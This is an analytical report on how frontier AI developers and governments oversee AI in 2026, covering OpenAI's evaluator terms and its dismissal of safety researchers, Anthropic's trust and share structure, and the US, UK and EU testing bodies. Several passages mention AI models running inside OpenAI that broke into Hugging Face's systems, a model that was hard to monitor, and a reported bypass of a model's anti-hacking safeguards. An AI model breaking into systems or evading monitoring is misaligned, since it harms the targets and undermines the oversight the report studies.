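OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Some limits also have good reasons. An evaluator who visits several developers could unintentionally carry one company's methods to another, and even a model's word probabilities can reveal details of its design. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, provided it has an end date.

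The ban on publishing results about internal models is harder to accept, because the Hugging Face break-in involved internal models. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, but the public will not see the results about internal models.

The most useful term in an overseer's agreement may be the right to report refusals. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, and Apollo Research secured similar rights. Readers can treat an unexplained refusal as a bad sign, which gives OpenAI some reason to grant requests. This works only if customers, investors or regulators read the reports and care.

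### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for it, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. When they disputed this, it replied that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described, Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reported. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it encourages critical debate about safety. It also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with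 several violations. It gave no specifics and did not connect the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 8 letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They said they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond what their jobs required. The Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, and OpenAI was writing its policies as the work went on. They also denied leaking a story to the press about how hard OpenAI's newest model was to monitor.

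Their accounts of what OpenAI told them differ. Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but did not put this in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni, who was working on a commitment between companies to keep AI reasoning readable, said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations. Wang said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, she had access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes.

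Outsiders can't tell who is right. The three have an obvious interest in their version, and an employer may have legal reasons to keep quiet about personnel matters even when it has strong evidence. They may also have broken a rule that OpenAI enforced more strictly against them than it would have against people in other jobs.

The dismissals' effect on other employees may matter more for oversight than the motive behind them. If staff can't tell which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired, they will say less, and the evaluator's E will fall even though its contract hasn't changed. The letter asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety groups. It also expressed concern that the company might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or sharply reducing auditors' access. OpenAI kept working with METR, which is among the four groups it chose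 in November, but the access was narrower than Altman had promised.

In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) and two co-authors, all of whom support AI whistleblowers, point out that OpenAI dismissed the employees soon after agreeing to outside evaluation. About two weeks after Altman's promise, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which developers agreed to work with an independent evaluator, and the dismissals came two days later. They also note that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it. Overseers therefore need sources of information that the developer doesn't control. Requiring victims to report break-ins to a regulator would provide one, as would legally protecting employees who answer an evaluator's questions.

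## How much power do the safety bodies inside AI companies have?

The three dismissed researchers sent their October letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, among others. That committee has the formal power to stop OpenAI from releasing a model. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot block a release, but it elects most of the company's directors. Both have much more legal power than earlier oversight bodies in the industry, though there is no public record of either blocking something executives wanted to do.

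Google's 2019 ethics council shows how little power such bodies had at first. In March, Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, eight outsiders who would meet four times that year to discuss the ethics of AI. The council could only give advice, and Google alone decided who sat on it, what they would hear and how long it lasted. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and another member resigned. Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it, before it had met.

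Six questions help in judging how much power a safety body has: who appoints and removes its members, who pays them, what it can stop, what information it receives, who can abolish it or rewrite its rules, and whether it has ever used its power.

### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh its mission alongside profit. The nonprofit that had founded the business became the OpenAI Foundation and stayed in control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have challenged the change in court, agreed not to object if OpenAI accepted their conditions. The company accepted California's conditions in a memorandum of understanding with Attorney General Rob Bonta.

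The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them at any time. But the two boards have almost the same members. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by advocates of stricter supervision of the company. If the Foundation decides by simple majority, removing a company director takes six votes. The two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board would need votes from at least four of the other nine, who would be voting on themselves or on close colleagues.

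The Foundation's board also chooses the members of the Safety and Security Committee, though the memorandum restricts that choice a little. The committee's chair can't be a company director, and within a year the Foundation had to have at least two directors, counting the chair, who were not on the company's board. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee when OpenAI signed the memorandum.

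On September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI gave the second of these places to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI and later for the US government. He also joined the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. Choosing him suggests that OpenAI did not want a compliant committee. But he is only one member, and he asked outsiders to judge developers by behavior and results they can verify, which a single appointment doesn't provide.

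The memorandum requires the Foundation to give the committee enough staff and resources. The Foundation can afford this because it owned about 26% of the company after the restructuring, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion. It doesn't have to ask the company for a budget every few years, as Meta's Oversight Board in effect does. But its wealth now depends on the company's value, so a delay that cut that value by $10 billion would cost the Foundation $2.6 billion. The directors wouldn't lose that money personally, though the Foundation would have less to spend on its mission.

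Some directors have personal interests too. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held stakes, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. Ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

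Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, a Safety Advisory Group of employees reviews a model's test results and makes a recommendation. Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates then decides whether to release the model. The committee can overrule that decision, and it can require more safeguards or halt the release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The memorandum also bars the company's directors from considering shareholders' profits when they decide safety questions.

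This is a real veto, but a release goes ahead unless the committee uses it. A drug company has to wait for the FDA's approval, whereas OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, only needs the committee not to object. Suppose the company makes 20 significant release decisions a year and the committee's part-time members have time to study only four closely. Altman's decision then stands in the other 16 unless somebody raises an alarm. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the committee has formal authority over all 20 decisions and real authority over perhaps four.

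The power to halt a release also does not prevent harm that models cause before release. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were running inside OpenAI, so there was no release to halt. The committee can review and require changes to how OpenAI develops and releases its models, but it would need to learn about a risky internal experiment in time to act.

**What the committee is told.** The chair can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives the same information as the directors. No outside evaluator has that kind of access. But directors mostly learn what executives choose to present, so the committee also needs other sources. Transluce will give it findings that the public won't see. Employees could tell it more, if the dismissals haven't made them too cautious.

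Because the two boards overlap, nine Foundation directors attend company meetings and already know the company's plans. A Foundation board made up entirely of outsiders would depend on the company for nearly everything it knew. But the nine have usually approved those plans themselves. A committee with an independent majority and full access to the company's board would keep most of the information without this conflict of interest, though the memorandum requires only an independent chair.

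**Who can abolish or change it.** OpenAI can't scrap the committee without breaking the memorandum, and it has to warn the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance. This is probably the arrangement's strongest protection, because OpenAI doesn't choose the officials who enforce it. But the protection depends on those officials' attention. Bonta's office is investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but a later attorney general might care less or agree to looser terms.

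In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. So outsiders can't tell whether the committee sometimes secures more time for testing or simply approves everything. OpenAI could publish the committee's interventions after, say, six months without revealing much of commercial value. The nonprofit's board did use its power to fire the chief executive once, in November 2023, but had to reinstate him within days.

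The *OpenAI Report Card*, produced by advocates, graded nonprofit control as having "Met the minimum requirements," but not the intent. It notes that David Vélez and Robin Vince, two bank executives who became directors in July 2026, joined both boards. It also criticizes OpenAI for removing safety from the wording of its mission and for dissolving four safety teams in roughly two years. Some of its conclusions go further than the evidence. For example, one year can't prove its claim that nobody could ever have expected OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit under this structure. Its count of overlapping directors is easier to check and more damaging.

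OpenAI says the nonprofit remains in control and now has the money to pursue its mission, as its chairman, Bret Taylor, argued when the company restructured. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen its AI safety law with shutdown controls and independent audits. Christiano, who has no obvious reason to flatter the company, wrote that the committee's other members and OpenAI's leadership were taking the risks seriously. Both sides could be right, since directors can care about safety and still find it hard to vote against a plan they helped make.

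### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it has no nonprofit parent. Its directors answer partly to a trust whose members are meant to have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's share offering, which closed on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026), left the trust in place and added the founders as a second center of control.

Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before an offering, sets out five classes of common stock, only one of which was for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The table is based on the first public version of the prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and on Zinner's account of the final version in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

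| Class | Who holds it | Vote | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
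| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders can choose all three by themselves. Selling more Class A shares does not dilute their majority. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), if the remaining founders can't agree, their votes are generally cast in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which would give public investors more influence.

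The trust can fill four of the seven seats, but Zinner reports that one of the four needs an additional approval. The trust can therefore fill only three seats on its own, one short of a majority.

Anthropic's trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when the company filed its final prospectus. Trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on renewals. The sitting trustees choose new ones by majority vote, and neither the founders nor the investors have a vote. This protection is unusual, since governments appoint regulators and central bankers. It also means that a trustee who wants another term mostly needs the support of the other trustees.

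The board's one formal check is that the trustees must notify its Nominating and Governance Committee before appointing a new trustee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sits on that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Nasdaq normally requires independent directors there, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board. So the trust's own power allows the company to put an executive on the committee that receives the notice. The notice requirement doesn't give the committee a veto, but it lets management raise objections before the trustees vote.

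The trustees are now Neil "Buddy" Shah, the trust's chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, also reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

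Cuéllar's move shows the clearest weakness in the rules on membership. There is no sign that he was lenient with the company as a trustee. But every trustee can now see that the role could lead to a senior job at Anthropic, and "financially disinterested" describes what trustees own today rather than what they might hope to earn. A one-year wait before taking such a job, like the one for senior US bank examiners, would be a very small burden on Anthropic.

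The trust's stock carries no right to profits, so it gives trustees no financial interest in Anthropic's share price. This creates less of a conflict of interest than OpenAI's arrangement, in which the Foundation owns a large part of the company. But because the stock produces no income, the trust depends on someone else, most likely the company, to pay for any staff or expert advice.

The trust can't stop anything directly. Under the prospectus, trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, and their influence comes through the directors they choose and the advice they give, as Popular AI points out. To block a release that Dario Amodei wanted, the trustees would have to persuade their directors to vote against him, or replace directors who refused. Both take time, and a new model may be days from release. The board's safety and risk committee is better placed to act quickly.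 Its two members in October, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both came from the trust's side of the board.

**What the trust is told.** Trustees advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially about AI's risks. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that the charter in force before the offering also required Anthropic to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The warning would let the trust act through its directors, but the requirement covers only the listed actions, which may not include a dangerous internal experiment. The trustees have jobs elsewhere, and their published powers include nothing comparable to the OpenAI chair's right to attend every board meeting.

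**Who can abolish or change it.** The rules on this have moved over time, always with some way around the trustees. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) listed three ways to amend the original arrangement:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree to a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree to one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
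- A supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

The third route was a failsafe for investors against trustees who misused their position. The required supermajority was to grow over time because the company expected its technology to become more powerful and the commitment to matter more. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the offering, objected that Anthropic had not published the details. Without them, outsiders could not work out how many votes a hostile group would need or whether a few large investors already had enough.

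loops found no provision in the charter before the offering that let shareholders override the trust. Converting its stock into ordinary shares required the trust's own consent. Any way to dismantle it therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October.

Since the offering, Anthropic's founders appear able to overrule the trust if the employees join them, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The employees' Class E stock exists to vote on a specified set of protections, so the staff act as a check on the founders. Large investors such as Amazon, with 14.6% of the stock, and Google, with 13.4%, have no part in overruling the trust because their shares are non-voting.

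Employees may have joined Anthropic because of its mission, and some would presumably refuse to weaken the trust. But the closest precedent is discouraging, because nearly all of OpenAI's employees sided with Altman against the board in 2023. Anthropic's employees might also trust founders they work with over trustees they have never met, especially if they own shares that would lose value in a crisis.

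Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has used its power to elect directors. In April 2026 it elected Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, which gave the trust's directors four of the seven board seats. Jay Kreps, another of the four, resigned in May, and by early October the trust had not replaced him. Its directors therefore held a majority for only a few weeks between April and October. By leaving the seat empty, the trustees let the board stay split three to three, with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, able to break ties.

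The vacancy shows that the right to elect a majority gives a body little power while it is slow to use that right. Trustees who expected a serious fight with management would probably have treated the seat as urgent. The delay may have an innocent explanation, though, because good directors who have no conflicts of interest with an AI company are hard to find. A tie may also never have occurred.

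### The case for the trust and the doubts

A public benefit corporation may balance the public's interest against profit, but the public has no way to remove directors who do it badly. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic argues that the legal form therefore wasn't enough, and that directors needed to answer to someone with no financial interest. Ordinary shareholders could replace directors for giving up revenue for safety, while the trustees can replace them for not doing so.

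The founders' vote serves a similar purpose by preventing investors from taking over the general vote and pushing for faster growth. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." Once most of them have left and their special share is gone, the board will switch to staggered three-year terms, which make a hostile takeover harder, according to KSL.

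There is also a case for letting someone overrule the trustees. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, and several American states' pension funds then sold almost $1 billion of Unilever holdings. The law professor Jesse Fried complained to Fortune (2026) that the board's members "could do whatever they wanted" and that Unilever couldn't easily remove them. Anthropic's four trustees, who choose their own successors, could also make a serious mistake that no voter or shareholder could correct.

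In 2022, Unilever sold Ben & Jerry's Israeli business to a local company over the objections of Ben & Jerry's independent board. Contracts protected the board's members and mandate, but Unilever still owned the assets.

The main doubt about the trust is whether it could win a dispute with the founders. Suppose its four directors lose confidence in Dario Amodei and vote four to three to dismiss him. If Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, Anthropic's staff and founders could vote to override the trust's authority, without having to threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did. The trustees would know this, so they would probably avoid the confrontation unless the evidence was strong enough to persuade the employees too. That threshold may be sensible for dismissing a founder, but it is a bad one for delaying a product, because employees will rarely have the time or information to judge whether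 a delay is worthwhile.

The trustees' backgrounds also affect what they will notice. Anthropic describes trustees as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but none of the four current trustees made their career in AI safety. Christiano, who did, was one of the original five and left in 2024. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Such a body may be good enough at choosing directors, but it is handicapped in judging whether management's account of a model's risks is complete.

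Money puts pressure on the board, whoever elects it. Anthropic has roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all of them for computing, and about $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, according to Zinner. Directors who wanted to hold back a model for six months would have to weigh the lost revenue, although the roughly $117 billion that Anthropic expects to keep from the share sales makes a short delay affordable. Some of the largest investors also supply the company with chips or computing power. They have no votes on general matters, just as Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023, but their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay. Zinner adds that the existence of these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

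OpenAI's committee has the more useful power, because it can halt a specific release and an outside official can require the company to keep it. Anthropic's trust is more independent, since its members choose each other and aren't company directors. An overseer that combined these strengths would have trustees who can't take a job at the company for some years, and they would appoint a committee with the right to halt both releases and risky internal work. It would also have a written agreement with an attorney general that neither founders nor staff could amend.

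### What other developers promise

Most other developers have nothing of this kind. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates developers' risk management, scored twelve developers' policies for handling catastrophic risks. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%.

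Independent oversight was among the weakest areas. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk, and it scored 75% on that question. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each got 25% for mentioning a similar role, and the median score was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, meaning their policies don't assign any staff outside the product teams to check whether the company follows its own rules. It was often unclear who made the final decision on a release or who could veto it.

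Governance was also the area where developers could improve most easily. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on each governance question would have scored 75%, compared with a median of 20%. On risk analysis and evaluation, the same approach would have earned only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance methods from other industries, while methods for measuring AI risk are still being developed. If so, the immaturity of the science doesn't explain why a developer lacks an internal auditor.

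The scores measure what companies wrote, so a developer could score low despite strong internal checks it never published, or score high on promises it ignores. Scoring also involves judgment, the benchmark comes from industries with decades of accidents to learn from, and companies have revised their policies since December 2025. But the written policies now have legal weight. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish such a policy and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. A company that promises only to "consider" a pause gives the state very little to enforce, and some of the twelve had made their promises vaguer in later versions without explaining why.

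## How much independence do governments' AI testing bodies have?

The United States and Britain each set up an AI safety institute in November 2023 without passing a law to define its job or protect its head. The American institute has since lost most of the independence it had in practice, while the British one seems to have kept more. The European Union's AI Office can legally force a developer to give it access to a model, but it is part of the European Commission and has no independence from it.

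### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

President Joe Biden had the Commerce Department create the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly its director on February 7, 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Leadership at U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024). Under Kelly, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). Kelly left in February 2025, about two weeks after Donald Trump took office.

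That June the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The center continued to test models, and NIST (2025) described it as the industry's main point of contact in the government.

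In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run the center, but he was out within a week. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the administration asked him to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a legal fight with the administration over military uses of its models. Mitchell reports that the Commerce Department says it picked someone else while Burns was still onboarding. No rule slowed the decision in either account.

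His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned on July 20 after three months. A Commerce official said that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). In early November the center still had no permanent head, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, was doing both jobs.

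In June, administration officials had also told the center to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. One of them was Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the office of Republican senator Ted Budd, reproduces his letter asking for publication to resume. Budd addressed it to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, rather than to Lutnick, whose department contains the center. This suggests that Budd already thought the White House was making the decisions.

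In September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). In November the Associated Press, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously, reported that officials at the center had been told to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026).

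### The administration's reasons

The administration told the Wall Street Journal little about the halt to public reports. The newspaper's sources called it a pause while agencies carried out Trump's executive order of June 2, and said officials were increasingly worried about people using advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That worry is reasonable, because a detailed report on how a model finds software flaws could help an attacker. Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency must build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, and the head of the NSA decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

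But the halt was still in force in November, five months later, and secrecy has spread to documents that contain no test results. The June order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. The White House finished the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. A classified test result could reveal a weakness in a model, but the danger in publishing the rules for testing is harder to see.

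An official gave a different reason for the move to the White House, saying that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes its decisions on AI. The administration did have a coordination problem, as Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were clashing over AI policy in June, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). A senior Commerce official also told The Information that in April Lutnick himself had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center.

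People who want a stronger center disagree about whether the move is bad. Some hope that being closer to the president will bring it more attention and money, while others fear that officials could soften its findings to please the industry. Both could happen, because policymakers are more likely to listen to a tester that reports directly to them, and can also suppress its findings more easily. The halt to publication makes any softening harder to detect, because outsiders have no reports to compare with what the government does.

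### The center's turnover rate

The center's record is short, so its turnover rate depends heavily on what counts as a change of head. The period from Kelly's appointment to early December 2026 is about 2.83 years. These counts ignore anybody who filled in between Kelly's departure and April 2026:

| Heads counted | Changes | Changes per year |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly, Burns, Fall and Raman | 3 | 1.06 |
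| Kelly, Fall and Raman (if Burns never really took office) | 2 | 0.71 |
| Kelly and Fall (leaving out the acting head too) | 1 | 0.35 |

Cukierman and colleagues treated a turnover rate above 0.2 to 0.25 as a sign of dependence in central banks. All three figures are above that range, and the highest is about the same as the rate for Turkey's central bank in the five years from July 2019. But the center's record is so short that even one change of head would have put it over the threshold.

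If heads left at random at a rate of 0.25 a year, we would expect roughly 0.7 changes over this period. The chance of two or more would be about 16%, and of three or more about 3.5%. Three changes would therefore be unusual for a stable body, but two would not. The 3.5% is too low, however, because it treats the changes as unrelated. Burns's removal led to Fall's temporary appointment, so one decision may account for two of the three changes.

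The threshold is also based on the idea that a central bank governor should outlast the government. The head of an office inside the Commerce Department has no such guarantee and normally leaves when the presidency changes, as Kelly did.

If the Washington Post's account is correct, the White House removed Burns because he had worked for Anthropic, before he had made any decision it could object to. Officials could reasonably have worried about a conflict of interest, since he would have been testing Anthropic's models. The usual remedy would have been to keep him out of work on Anthropic, though that would have excluded him from work on one of the most important developers. Either way, the White House's power to choose the head was unlimited in practice.

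### Where the government used its power

The US government did use strong powers over AI developers in 2026, but not through the center.

On June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive that barred all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

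The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around the safeguards that stop people from using Fable for hacking. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that it had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The department lifted the controls on June 30 after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day, according to the notice that Willison (2026) quotes.

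Some observers thought the administration was punishing Anthropic. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its models after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that others thought Anthropic had brought the directive on itself by describing Mythos as too dangerous for general release. Without a published finding, outsiders can't tell whether the directive was a sincere precaution, retaliation or some of both. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

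The center seems to have tested the model days before the directive, and officials briefed Fall on what the model could do, but the center's work apparently had little influence on the result, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Lutnick signed the letter after a struggle for influence that involved several business leaders, Bessent and the White House chief of staff. Amazon took its worries about the safety of Anthropic's models to Bessent, whose department doesn't oversee AI testing. Bessent and the chief of staff later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

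In Aghion and Tirole's model, the better-informed side often gets its way. Here the center probably knew the most about the AI model, and it belonged to the department that issued the order. Yet its knowledge gave it little real authority, because the officials who made the decision could rely on other sources. It is also possible that the center agreed with the order, but its assessment is not public, so there is no way to know.

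The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also has power that the center lacks. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), which summarizes Curi's report. The commission also plans to compel top executives to testify, according to Curi's source.

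A company can't refuse these demands as it could the center's requests, although it can contest them in court. But the investigation concerns possible harm to consumers, so it may not cover the risks that most worry AI safety researchers. It also depends on commissioners whom the president has been able to dismiss at will since the Supreme Court's June decision in *Slaughter*. He could shut down an investigation that embarrassed a favored company, or encourage one into a company he disliked. There is no evidence that he has done either here.

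The investigation also covers METR, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). The FTC could in principle obtain material that METR had agreed to keep out of its public reports, which would partly make up for METR's dependence on the companies' goodwill. But developers might show evaluators less if they expected the government to obtain the material.

### The UK AI Security Institute

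Britain's institute has no more legal protection than the American center. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which appoints its director, and no act of Parliament sets out its duties. Developers choose whether to let it test their models. In November 2024 the government said it planned to make developers' voluntary commitments legally binding and to move the institute further from ministers' control. By the summer of 2026 the institute still had no regulatory powers.

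The British institute has much more money than the US center, though. Congress gives the center $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget according to ABC News, which would put the institute at around $80 million. Transformer also counts a $10 million loan that the center is spreading over two years, bringing its annual funding to $15 million, and puts the institute's funding at almost six times that, or just under $90 million. The institute also has more than three times as many staff.

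Funding seems to matter. OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, and none from the American center. This is imperfect evidence, since the center may have reported flaws that the companies chose not to mention. Still, developers have a reason to keep cooperating with a tester that finds problems they missed. That gives the institute some protection that doesn't depend on the law, but only while developers find it useful, and they might become less willing to cooperate if it recommended delaying a release.

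The institute is also close to the government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. In Washington, critics saw a similar closeness to the White House as a threat. Unlike the US government, the British government has not stopped its institute from publishing or removed a new director within days. Closeness to the government gives an overseer influence as long as the government wants to hear its findings, but the British institute has no legal protection if a future government does not.

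Ministers have already changed the mandate of the UK's AI testing body once. In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, told it to concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day, the government also announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services. One department therefore tries to attract AI companies and also tests their models, as the Commerce Department does in the United States. The new focus may be sensible for a small technical team, but no statute prevented the change.

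### The EU AI Office

The AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three. The European Commission created it by a decision in January 2024. The EU's AI Act, a binding law, made the Commission the supervisor of companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and the Commission acts through the office. These companies' duties under the Act began in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on August 2, 2026.

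Under the Act, the Commission can require a developer to hand over documents. If those are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, it can evaluate the model and demand access to it, including its source code. It can order a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict a model's availability in the European market or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Developers can challenge fines before the EU's Court of Justice.

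These powers belong to the Commission, which also appoints the office's director and funds the office from its own budget. The office has no formal independence from the Commission, but the Commission has a good deal of independence from national governments. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, and their five-year terms don't follow national elections. A French minister who wanted gentler treatment for a French developer could lobby the commissioners but could not order the office to do anything.

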